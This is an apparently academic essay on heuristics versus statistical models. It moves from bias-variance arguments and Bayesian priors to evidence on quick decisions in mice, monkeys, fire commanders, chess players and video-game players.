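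Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, compares two ways for police to estimate where a burglar lives from the locations of the crimes. The burglar in the example committed 15 burglaries in Baltimore County, Maryland, while living at one address. The simple method takes the average position of the crimes. A more elaborate model assumes that the chance of a burglar living at a given distance from a crime falls exponentially with distance, combines these chances over all the crimes, and picks the most probable location. Brighton repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 15 crimes. The average position was closer to the burglar's home with fewer than nine crimes, and the elaborate model was closer with more. With all 15, the elaborate model was almost exactly right, while the average position was about 1.5 kilometres out. This is only one burglar, and the method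 understates variance in the larger samples, where it must fall to zero at 15 because there is only one way to draw all 15 crimes.

### The case for biased minds

Psychologists have usually explained heuristics as a way of saving effort by giving up some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that heuristics can be more accurate than methods that use more information, even when gathering and processing information takes no effort, which they call a less-is-more effect. They asked experienced decision theorists how the take-the-best heuristic would compare with multiple regression, the standard method of fitting a weight to each cue. The theorists usually guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse. Take-the-best and tallying, another heuristic, predicted slightly better than regression on average across 20 data sets that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had assembled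 in 1999, although regression fitted the known cases better. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods used 7.7.

Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute such results to variance. Their best evidence is a comparison between take-the-best and a "greedy" version, which recalculates each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. This accounts for overlap between cues but leaves fewer pairs for each estimate. Both versions produce the same kind of model, an ordered list of cues, so neither is more flexible. The greedy version provably fits past data at least as well. Yet in *The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015), take-the-best was better at predicting which of two German cities was larger.

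To find out why, Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments. Take-the-best performed better in the first, where every cue was always right when it distinguished between the options, but some cues distinguished between them far more often than others. The greedy version performed better in the second, where the cues were uncorrelated and each was much less valid than the one before. Earlier theorists had considered those conditions ideal for take-the-best. In both environments, almost all of the difference in performance came from variance.

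These experiments support only part of the paper's subtitle, *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, so bias cannot explain its success. The half-hour rule illustrates the subtitle better, because it eliminates variance by introducing some bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton don't claim that simple rules are always more accurate, and *The bias bias* cites a theorem that rules this out. Averaged over all possible problems, any two forecasting methods are equally accurate, so a method can do well only if it suits the problem.

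### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) pose the most serious challenge in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They accept that heuristics often beat regression on small samples but deny that ignoring information is the reason. They argue that heuristics do well because they act as a very strong prior, while regression does badly because it has none. If so, a moderate prior should beat both, just as the blend beat the half-hour rule and the observed average.

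Their first model, called half-ridge, starts from ridge regression. Code each cue as +1 if it favours the first option, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. Ordinary regression looks for the weights w that minimize the squared error on the training cases. Ridge regression minimizes

(squared error) + θ · (sum of the squared weights)

so it pulls the weights towards zero. This is equivalent to starting with a bell-shaped prior for each weight, centred on zero with standard deviation η, where θ = σ²/η² and σ² is the variance of the noise. A small η means a strong prior. Half-ridge also assumes that the learner knows each cue's direction, for example that a higher league position never makes a football team less likely to win. It therefore keeps only the half of the bell curve with the right sign.

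As η shrinks towards zero, the prior outweighs any fixed amount of data. The distribution of each weight, measured in units of η, approaches the half bell curve it started from, which has an average of √(2/π), or about 0.8. Every weight is therefore close to 0.8η, whatever the training cases were. Only the ratios between weights matter for choosing between two options, and these ratios approach 1. With equal weights, the model makes the same choices as tallying.

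For example, if one of two uncorrelated cues is right in 16 of twenty comparisons and the other in 12, ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.2, a ratio of 3 to 1. With σ = 1, half-ridge gives a ratio of about 2.2 when η is 1, 1.4 when η is 0.1, and 1.04 when η is 0.01.

Parpart and colleagues tested half-ridge on the same 20 data sets, whose subjects range from house prices to how long mammals sleep. They trained it on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and tested it on the rest, repeating this a thousand times for each size. A prior of intermediate strength did best on all 20 data sets at every training size. Half-ridge with no pull towards zero, which is ordinary regression with weights required to have the right signs, also did better than tallying. This suggests that ordinary regression does poorly on small samples largely because it gets the direction of some cues wrong.

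A second model covers take-the-best and learns the cue directions from data. It makes a separate copy of the outcome for each cue and uses all the cues to predict every copy. The prior penalizes only the "cross-weights", which connect a cue to other cues' copies. Without a penalty, the prediction for every copy is the same as in ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, the prediction for each copy depends only on its own cue, whose weight is 2v − 1. Choosing by the largest output is then the same as take-the-best, and counting the signs of the outputs is the same as tallying.

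With 10 or 20 training comparisons, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 of the 20 data sets, and tallying beat it on 11. Parpart and colleagues write in the main text that an intermediate prior again did best on all 20 data sets, but in the appendix they write that it "usually" did for the take-the-best version. Take-the-best is less closely linked to Bayesian inference than tallying is. Parpart and colleagues had to add the "largest output" rule by hand, and they acknowledge that copying the outcome makes the model an incorrect description of the task.

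They also reanalysed a data set of 22 houses (231 pairs) and ten cues, such as the number of bedrooms, to show how the amount of data matters. Take-the-best predicted the more expensive house better than regression did after training on 20 pairs, but worse after training on 100. Because Parpart and colleagues sampled pairs rather than houses, most houses in the test had already appeared in training. When they sampled whole houses in their larger simulations, the heuristics gained slightly on regression, but intermediate priors still did best.

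Parpart and colleagues tried about twenty prior strengths and checked which predicted best, but a learner with ten comparisons has to choose a strength without seeing the answers. This weakens all the results for intermediate priors. The best strength was roughly the same at every training size, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but it differed between data sets. A learner would therefore need some other source of knowledge about which strength to use.

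### Computing costs and unknown odds

Defenders of heuristics can reply that the better methods require too much computation. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* points out that no person or machine can compute the best strategy for chess, so every player has to use something simpler. Parpart and colleagues accept that their intermediate models might also require too much computation for the brain. But this reply brings back the old idea that heuristics save effort by sacrificing accuracy, which Gigerenzer and Brighton set out to refute. It is also weak for machines, at least on problems this small, because a computer can run ridge regression with ten cues almost instantly.

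In *The bias bias*, Brighton and Gigerenzer recommend cutting computation as a way to look for methods with low variance, because methods that need little computing are often inflexible. The two properties don't always go together, as the comparison with the greedy version showed. The advice is sensible for a researcher, but the simplest method found may not be the best.

In their other reply, they question the prior itself. Bayesian inference makes the best use of data if its model is correct, but Brighton argues that nobody can write down a correct model for much of the natural and social world. He draws on the statistician Leo Breiman's distinction between two approaches. Some statisticians model the process that generates the data and derive the best response to that model. Others treat the process as a black box, try several methods and keep whichever predicts best. Brighton places heuristics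 in the second tradition, where a method can be good without anyone calling it optimal.

His examples include investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for work that included a formula for dividing money optimally among a number of funds, given the averages, variances and correlations of their returns. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 such optimizing models with the rule of giving each of N funds an equal share, using ten years of past data to predict each following month. Over seven investment problems, equal shares ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return, fifth on another, and second on how little trading was needed. Markowitz's formula is optimal only if the investor knows the true averages and correlations, and ten years of data are too few to estimate them with much certainty.

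Brighton's argument limits what Parpart and colleagues can conclude from theory, because their claim that more information can never hurt assumes a correct model. It weakens their simulation results less, since they could find that moderate priors predicted better on 20 real data sets without assuming any prior was true. Breiman's second group would accept that kind of test. Brighton himself lists ridge-style penalties among the ways to reduce variance, so both sides agree that a learner with little data should avoid fitting it too closely. Using a heuristic instead of a moderate prior makes most sense when computing power is limited or when nothing indicates how strong the prior should be.

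### Environments that suit simple rules

A simple rule is as accurate as the full weighted sum if both always choose the same option, so researchers have looked for conditions that guarantee this. Let Δxᵢ be option A's value on cue i minus option B's, with the cues coded so that all weights are positive and ordered from largest weight to smallest. The linear rule chooses A if w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … is above zero. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) examines three conditions under which one can determine the linear rule's choice without knowing the exact weights.

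Option A **dominates** option B if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Take-the-best, tallying and any weighted sum whose weights have the right signs then all choose A.

**Cumulative dominance** is a weaker condition. It holds for A if the running total of the differences, added from the most important cue downwards, never falls below zero and is above it at least once. In the example of the two cities, the differences are 0, 1, −1, −1 and the running totals are 0, 1, 0, −1, so the condition fails, which is why take-the-best and tallying could disagree. If B had no trade fair, the totals would be 0, 1, 0, 0, and A would win under any weights in that order. Take-the-best would still choose A, but tallying would produce a tie, which is the only way it can fall short when the condition holds. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance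 and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, had earlier used this condition to study how well heuristics perform with yes-or-no cues.

**Noncompensatory weights** are weights that each exceed the sum of all the smaller ones, such as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With yes-or-no cues, the later cues together can't outweigh the first one that separates the options, so take-the-best always agrees with the linear rule if it checks the cues in order of weight.

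Şimşek looked for these conditions in 51 data sets from fields such as ecology, medicine and sport, with between 3 and 21 cues each. The averages were:

| Condition | Original cues | Cues reduced to yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance (share of pairs) | 25% | 51% |
| Cumulative dominance (share of pairs) | 58% | 87% |
| First separating cue agrees with the linear rule (share of pairs) | 83% | 93% |
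| Noncompensatory weights (share of fitted models) | – | 17% |

(The dominance figures include pairs that are equal on the cues.)

Truly noncompensatory weights were rare, and in 32 of the 51 data sets they hardly ever occurred. Even so, the first separating cue nearly always gave the same answer as the full weighted sum. This can happen even when the first weight is smaller than the others combined. In the two-city example, the cue weights are 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, but for this pair the football team still outweighs the combined effect of the cues below it. With yes-or-no cues, deciding by the first separating cue was on average 98% as accurate as the linear rule.

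These figures make the heuristics look somewhat better than they are. Splitting each measurement at its median into "high" and "low" discards information, which lowered the linear rule's accuracy from 79% to 74%. Şimşek also took the order and direction of the cues from a linear rule trained on nearly all the data. The results therefore show that simple rules need not add much bias, but they don't show that someone with a few observations would put the cues in the right order. The 51 data sets include the 20 that Parpart and colleagues used, and many come from textbooks, whose authors presumably chose cues that matter.

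### Learning to use a heuristic

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, asked whether a learner would arrive at heuristics without anyone building them in. They used meta-learning, in which a system practises on many small tasks until it becomes good at learning new ones. Their system was a neural network with a memory of the task so far. In each task, it made ten comparisons between two options with four numerical cues, and was told the right answer after each one. The true weights of the cues changed from task to task, so the network had to estimate them each time.

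Binz and colleagues trained the network to minimize

(prediction error) + β · (description length)

where the description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network. With β above zero, the network pays for complexity. They measured how unequal its estimated weights were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if all four weights are equal and 0.75 if only one of them differs from zero.

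When the cues came ranked by importance, the limited network put nearly all the weight on the top cue, as in one-reason rules such as take-the-best. When it had the cues' directions but not their ranking, it gave them nearly equal weights, as in tallying. When it had neither, it used varied combinations of weights that matched no familiar heuristic. Without the penalty, the network tended to use heuristics in the first few comparisons but moved to weighted combinations as the evidence built up.

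Scarce data alone therefore produced only a tendency towards heuristics, and the heuristics themselves appeared only when resources were limited. This fits Parpart and colleagues' view that a learner with unlimited resources does best by combining all the relevant information with a suitable prior. The limit is on the length of the instructions, not the time taken over each decision, so it is closer to Zador's genomic bottleneck than to the pressure on a driver with two seconds to act.

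Binz and colleagues also tested the predictions on people. In one experiment, 28 students guessed which of two aliens would win a sports contest from four numbers, which they knew were listed in order of importance. They were right 68% of the time, about as often as someone using only the most important number would be. The researchers report that across three such experiments, the vast majority of participants used a heuristic when the theory predicted they would.

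The network had a good prior because Binz and colleagues drew its practice and test tasks from the same source. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* presents this as an advantage of the method, since a model can learn which patterns are likely from many realistic problems, without researchers having to specify the patterns in advance. Researchers still have to supply the problems. Evolution and earlier experience supply them for people and animals, but only the kinds that they or their ancestors have met.

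A prior from the wrong source can be worse than no prior. Suppose the traveller with the half-hour rule moves to a city where the bus takes 50 minutes on average, and keeps blending the rule with observed journey times as before. After five journeys, the traveller's estimate of the average is typically off by about 14 minutes, compared with 4.5 minutes for someone who averages the five times. After fifty journeys, the traveller's error has fallen to about 4 minutes, while someone who ignores the data and still estimates half an hour is off by 20.

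## Experiments on quick responses in animals and people

A mouse raised in a laboratory has never met a hawk, so if it reacts sensibly the first time something swoops at it, the response must be largely inherited. Yilmaz and Meister (2013) tested for such a response in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*. They put each mouse in a box 48 centimetres square, with a nest in one corner and a computer screen overhead, and let it explore for ten minutes. When the mouse reached the middle of the box, a black disc appeared on the screen against a grey background. The disc grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in a quarter of a second, roughly from the width of a thumb at arm's length to that of a spread hand. It stayed that size for another quarter of a second, and the display repeated 15 times.

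Most of the ten mice in the first group ran to the nest, and the rest froze, often until the display ended. Three started their run within 250 milliseconds, before the disc had finished growing, although one mouse was already heading for the nest and only sped up. The mice responded to the first disc they saw, so they needed no practice.

Yilmaz and Meister then used 30 more mice to find out what set off the response. No mouse fled within a second from a white expanding disc, a white shrinking disc or a disc that darkened without growing. A black disc expanding below a transparent floor caused no escapes. Mice fled within a second when the disc grew by 35 degrees per second, but not when it grew ten times faster or ten times slower. The trigger is therefore quite narrow, but it is not unique to hawks. A mouse loses little by fleeing from a harmless disc, and Nesse's smoke detector principle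 predicts this kind of false alarm.

The ancestors of these mice never saw a computer screen, but many saw dark shapes that grew quickly overhead. Whether the event counts as new therefore depends on how one describes it, as with the collapsing gantry. Here, though, Yilmaz and Meister tested which description the mouse's brain uses.

An inherited response can still depend on an animal's living conditions. The laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the study, and mice of the same strain behaved differently in the two places. The Harvard mice always fled and never froze. Yilmaz and Meister suspected that differences in housing were the cause, and published only the Caltech data.

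Later researchers traced parts of the circuit. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* describes a cell in the mouse retina that responds strongly to looming but not to similar kinds of motion. The cell passes its signal to two types of output cell, one of which Yilmaz and Meister had listed as a candidate. The signals go on to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. According to *Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates*, stimulating neurons there can make a mouse freeze or flee when no disc is present, and silencing them impairs the response to a real disc.

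The mouse also has more than one response. *Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray* compares 30 trials of each kind and reports that expanding discs mostly caused flight, while discs that swept across the screen mostly caused freezing. This would make sense if the mouse takes a sweeping disc for a bird that hasn't noticed it yet, but we can't confirm that directly.

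### The disputed evidence on snakes

The anthropologist Lynne Isbell proposed that snakes, as early predators of primates, shaped the evolution of primate vision. If so, monkeys and people should spot snakes quickly without having learned to. The best evidence comes from recordings in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that handles visual signals. *Testing the snake-detection hypothesis* reports that in macaques that had had no chance to encounter a snake, some pulvinar neurons responded faster and more strongly to pictures of snakes than to angry monkey faces, monkey hands or geometrical shapes. Van Le, Isbell and colleagues (2014) later reported in *Monkey Pulvinar Neurons Fire Differentially to Snake Postures* that the response depends on the snake's posture.

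Monkeys can have neurons that respond to snakes without fleeing from them, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates* cites a study in which monkeys with no experience of snakes tended to avoid snake models. But in the 1980s Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys showed little fear of snakes until they watched another monkey react fearfully to one. When Cook and Mineka edited videotapes so that the other monkey seemed afraid of flowers, the monkeys watching did not learn to fear flowers. On this evidence, rhesus monkeys mainly inherit a readiness to learn fear of snakes quickly, which would not protect a monkey that met its first snake alone.

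In studies of people, it is hard to separate inherited responses from learned ones. Van Strien and Isbell (2017), in *Snake scales, partial exposure, and the Snake Detection Theory*, showed volunteers a rapid stream of close-up pictures and recorded electrical activity at the back of the head 225 to 300 milliseconds after each picture. The response was larger for snake skin than for lizard skin or feathers. Adults have heard about snakes all their lives, so their response could be learned. *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain* reports a distinctive response in infants too, which makes a learned explanation less likely. But a distinctive brain response is not fear, and it doesn't show what an infant would do. The case for an inherited quick reaction is much stronger for mice shown looming discs than for primates shown snakes.

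### How fire commanders decide

A fire commander's quick decisions have to rest largely on learning, because no human ancestor commanded a fire crew. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 American fire officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) broke 32 incidents down into 156 decision points, moments at which the officer could have done something else. The officers said that they had made hardly any decisions, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices between options.

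At 127 of the 156 points, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the usual action for it. At 18 points the officers compared options, and at 11 they had to invent a course of action. The officers estimated that they made 78% of the decisions in under a minute. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a commander usually thinks of one plausible action, imagines carrying it out, and goes ahead if it seems to work. If it doesn't, he changes it or moves on to the next most plausible action. This is similar to Simon's example of a house seller who takes the first acceptable offer.

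One fire, at an oil pumping station, was new to everybody involved and took almost a week to contain. The local firefighters compared options or invented new ones at 12 of its 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in the other incidents. Nine of the decisions took more than five minutes, some took hours, and the officers eventually brought in consultants. They therefore relied less on recognition and more on slower methods when the situation was unfamiliar. But this fire also left more time to think, and several departments had to agree on what to do, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason.

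In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. The officer had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, noise and effect of the water did not fit the pattern he knew from other fires. He could act well without understanding the fire because he saw that something was wrong and had a safe action ready.

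The study is better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide. Klein and colleagues did not score the decisions, and they mention errors of judgement in some incidents. They relied on officers' memories, and four of the incidents were more than five years old. They also had to suggest some of the alternatives themselves, because officers often could not think of any, and they did not formally check whether two people would code an interview the same way. Officers may also remember when a sixth sense saved their crew but forget, or never have noticed, when it led them to evacuate a structurally sound building.

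### First thoughts and time pressure in sport and chess

Decisions are easier to score in sport and chess. In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) proposed that experienced players think of options roughly in order of quality, so they do well to stop after a few and choose the first. *We Know More Than We Can Tell* reports this pattern in expert handball players and golfers, and adds that experienced golfers holed more putts when they had only a few seconds than when they had unlimited time. In *When to blink and when to think*, a study of 54 handball players, those who preferred to decide intuitively made faster and better choices than those who preferred to deliberate. But the study did not assign players to a style, and the experts were more intuitive as a group, so skill could explain the better choices.

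Chess players have ratings that measure their skill, and computer programs can judge their moves. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, showed 34 players four positions each. Players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four more minutes to settle on a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, rated each move from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move). Masters chose better moves than near-experts, both at first and in their final choices, but only the near-experts improved with more time. With only ten masters and four positions, the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement among the masters.

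Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 generally weaker players. The players' first ideas were not reliably better than their second, third or fourth. The average rating was 2.32 for the 15-second moves and 2.93 for the final ones. In tactical positions, where the best move depends on concrete threats, the average rose from 2.22 to 3.11, but in strategic positions it rose only from 2.41 to 2.75. Raab and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. They report significance tests comparing tactical with strategic positions, but none comparing fast moves with slow ones. The experiment was also an online survey, and although the instructions ruled out outside help, four minutes is long enough to consult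 a chess program.

Extra time therefore seems to help weaker players more than masters, at least in positions like these. Medvegy and colleagues cite other chess studies with conflicting results, one favouring quick choices and another in which deliberation improved them. They also cite Adriaan de Groot's finding that a world champion understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes. This shows the value of skill, but not whether the champion would have benefited from more time.

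Time pressure can also take away the benefit of a good method. Klein and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which training in systematic ways of making decisions improved people's decisions when they had enough time, but there was no sign that it helped when they had to hurry. On the reasoning problems that De Neys discusses, haste lowered accuracy only modestly. The effect of haste on accuracy depends so much on what the person already knows that no single figure can summarize it.

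A chess position can be new to a master and still contain familiar patterns. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that masters recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. In their experiments, a master's advantage over weaker players in remembering positions mostly disappeared when they placed the pieces at random. They tested memory rather than choice of moves, but the result fits the idea that a master's good first thoughts depend on patterns seen before.

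### The gaze heuristic

A player who runs to catch a high ball could in principle work out where it will land from its speed, direction, spin and the wind. The gaze heuristic avoids the calculation. For a ball that is already high in the air, the rule is:

1. Fix your eyes on the ball.
2. Start running.
3. Adjust your speed so that the angle of your gaze stays the same.

The rule works for a simple geometrical reason. If the ball is at height h above eye level and at horizontal distance d from the player, the angle of gaze α satisfies

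tan α = h / d.

Suppose a falling ball is 20 metres up and 20 metres away horizontally, so the player looks up at it at an angle of 45 degrees. If the player keeps the angle at 45 degrees, the ball will be 10 metres away when it is 10 metres up, and 1 metre away when it is 1 metre up. The distance reaches zero when the height does, so the player and the ball arrive together.

While the ball is still rising, the angle has to grow, and the physicist Seville Chapman worked out in 1968 how it should do so. Ignore air resistance, and let T be the total flight time, u the ball's horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At time t, the height is (g/2) · t · (T − t). For a player standing where the ball will come down, the distance is u · (T − t). Dividing one by the other gives

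tan α = g · t / (2u),

which grows at a steady rate. If tan α grows faster and faster, the ball will land behind the player, who should back up. If its growth slows, the ball will drop in front, and the player should run in. In the 1990s Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed people running to catch balls and found that they adjusted their speed in roughly this way.

The player tracks only one angle and doesn't need to know the ball's speed, its spin or the wind, so the rule works unusually well in some kinds of new situations. If the ball has an unfamiliar weight or a gust moves it, the angle changes and the player corrects for the change without having to identify its cause. Pilots can use a similar constant-angle rule to judge whether they will reach a runway, as the crew that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 reportedly did. The player still has to run fast enough and keep the ball in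 sight. The rule is also less of a snap judgement than most heuristics, because the player keeps correcting.

*We Know More Than We Can Tell* says that outfielders use the gaze heuristic without being fully aware of it. Most people who catch well could not have described the heuristic, but the paper says coaches can now teach it explicitly.

### A video game without familiar meanings

People bring so many assumptions to a new task that it is hard to see what each contributes. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed the assumptions one at a time. They built a small game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and opens a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal. Then they made versions that looked different but had the same layout and the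 same shortest route to the door. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played twice.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Picture turned sideways, so things fall across the screen | about 3 | more than in the original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than in the original |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
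| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space filled, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues to objects removed at once | 20 | 40 |

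In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But the blocks still stood out from the background, and players treated them as places worth visiting. When decoy blocks hid them, players could no longer rely on that cue either. Players saved some time by knowing what a key is for, and more by assuming that distinct objects are worth investigating.

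Without any visual clues, players explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because struggling players tend to quit and nobody could play for more than half an hour.

Some of the delay might come from cluttered pictures rather than lost assumptions. To check, the researchers trained a learning program with no prior knowledge of games on smaller versions. It took about 4 million actions on the ordinary version, and did about as well without familiar meanings, visible objects or clear platforms. It was slower only when similar things no longer looked alike, by a factor of nearly two. The test doesn't rule out clutter as a problem for people, who may find a screen full of patches tiring to look at.

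Dubey and colleagues compare their results with studies of infants. Babies expect objects to hold together as they move by two months, begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise particular kinds of object quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Removing the assumptions that appear earliest also hurt players most. This suggests a layered prior, in which specific knowledge that people must have learned, such as what keys do, sits on top of general expectations that evolution may have supplied. The match is suggestive at best, since it involves only a few assumptions and one game, and the experiment cannot directly show which assumptions people inherit.

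The same assumptions can make people perform worse. In another game, a robot stood near a princess, and rewards were hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### When a quick response deserves trust

Kahneman became known for documenting errors of intuition and Klein for documenting its successes, but over several years of working together they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. In their view, people can develop skilled intuition only if their environment has reliable cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They expect nurses to develop good intuitions about sick infants, but they don't expect traders to develop them about future share prices, because prices would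 already reflect any public information that predicted them.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

Kahneman and Klein also warn against using confidence as a guide. People feel sure when the information in front of them fits together, even if it is scarce and poor. Experts may notice that a situation is odd, as the officer in the burning house did, but Kahneman and Klein doubt that people are any good at telling their own sound intuitions from their faulty ones. They advise examining the environment and the person's history of learning instead.

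The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene reached a related conclusion about moral judgement. In a 2014 passage quoted in the lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles*, he argued that fast processes can get the information they need only from genes, culture or personal experience. He calls a problem unfamiliar if all three have left us poorly prepared for it, and says it would then be a "cognitive miracle" if our instincts were reliably good. He therefore advises relying less on automatic emotional responses to unfamiliar moral problems and more on conscious reasoning.

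The mice had no practice or feedback, so Kahneman and Klein's second condition implies that their response should not be trusted. Greene's list does cover the mice, because it includes genes. Kahneman and Klein were writing about professionals, and would probably accept that the necessary practice and feedback can occur over a lineage's evolution, with predation by hawks as the feedback.

*Cognitive Miracles* points out a difficulty with Greene's principle. People immediately follow the physical events in a cartoon, though their ancestors never saw cartoons, because the brain's rules for moving objects happen to apply to drawings. Whether a problem is unfamiliar thus depends on how the fast process works, and in ethics we may not know that. We then risk arguing in a circle by taking every quick success as proof that the problem was familiar after all. One way to avoid this is to establish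 first which cues a response depends on, as Yilmaz and Meister did with their discs, and then predict where it will fail. Another, which Greene suggests for moral questions, is to treat disagreement among well-informed people as a sign that the problem is unfamiliar.

### Did anyone succeed quickly at something wholly new?

None of these experiments clearly shows quick success in a situation new to both the individual and its ancestors. The looming disc matched an old danger, and the chess positions were new arrangements of known patterns. The pumping station fire comes closest to being new to everyone, and there the firefighters slowed down and asked for help, much as Greene would advise. Kahneman and Klein similarly note that firefighters have had no opportunity to learn what to expect in a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around the building's structure.

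In two cases where the situation was only partly new, people coped quickly because most of it was familiar and they could tell, or soon find out, which part was not. No species evolved in a world where things fall sideways, yet Dubey's players finished that version of the game in about three minutes. They could still recognise the ladders, the key and the door, and had only one thing to relearn. The officer in the burning house did not know what kind of fire he was in, but he knew what fires are normally like and where the exit was.

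These results are weaker evidence against quick success in wholly new situations than they may seem, because almost none of the researchers set out to test it. Such a test is also hard to design. Even in the hardest version of the game that Dubey and colleagues gave to volunteers, objects still fell down and the left arrow still moved the figure left. When the researchers changed these rules too, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

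Greene's advice to reason more depends on having time to reason and something to reason from. The officer had perhaps a minute, and would have done badly to spend it working out where the fire was. The players in the hardest version had plenty of time but little to go on. They got through by trial and error, dying about 40 times each in the game. The officer could not have used that method with only one attempt.

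## Simple rules against learned models on small real data sets

Researchers can compare different rules on a table of past cases, whereas nobody can rerun the fire to see how the officer would have fared with another rule. One such table lists 50 American cities, each with its rate of homelessness and six cues, such as unemployment and average temperature. The researchers draw some of the cities at random, and each method learns from those cities alone. It then predicts which city has the higher rate in every pair of the remaining cities. The researchers repeat this with a thousand or more draws and average the scores, so that one lucky draw doesn't determine the result.

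Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran their 1999 contest in this way, with half of each data set for learning, the other half for testing, and 1,000 repetitions. Besides regression, take-the-best and tallying, they entered two other methods. Minimalist works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. Naive Bayes combines the validities of all the cues as if the cues were independent. The shares of correct predictions were:

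| Method | Yes-or-no cues | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 65% | – |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | – |

Take-the-best beat regression by three points when the researchers reduced every cue to a yes or a no, but the two tied when they kept the original numbers. The well-known win was therefore partly due to a simplification that hurt regression more. Naive Bayes, which uses every cue, did best on the yes-or-no cues. The tie is still surprising. With the original numbers, take-the-best hardly ever gets past its first cue, because two cities, for example, seldom have exactly the same average temperature.

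### Learning from two to ten objects

Half a data set is a lot of experience for someone in a new situation. Critics also doubted that take-the-best was as simple as it looked, since someone has to rank the cues first. Juslin and Persson calculated in 2002 that ranking nine cues over 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons, one for each cue in each of the 3,403 pairs of cities.

In *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) replied by testing the methods with much smaller training sets, of two to ten objects. They used 19 of the 20 data sets and repeated each test 5,000 times. Two objects allow one comparison, and seven allow 21. With seven objects, take-the-best with the original numbers was right 74% of the time, compared with 76% after learning from half of the objects. It was the best method at every size except two objects, where tallying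 was slightly ahead. Regression did not overtake tallying until the training sets had nine objects.

With two training objects, naive Bayes was right 50% of the time. Two objects give only one comparison, so each cue's validity is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Naive Bayes multiplies validities together, and the zeros usually reduce both options' scores to zero, so it has to guess. Calculating validity as (R + 1) / (R + W + 2), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong comparisons, raised accuracy to 58%. This formula amounts to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a cue that has been right once gets a validity of 2/3 instead of 1.

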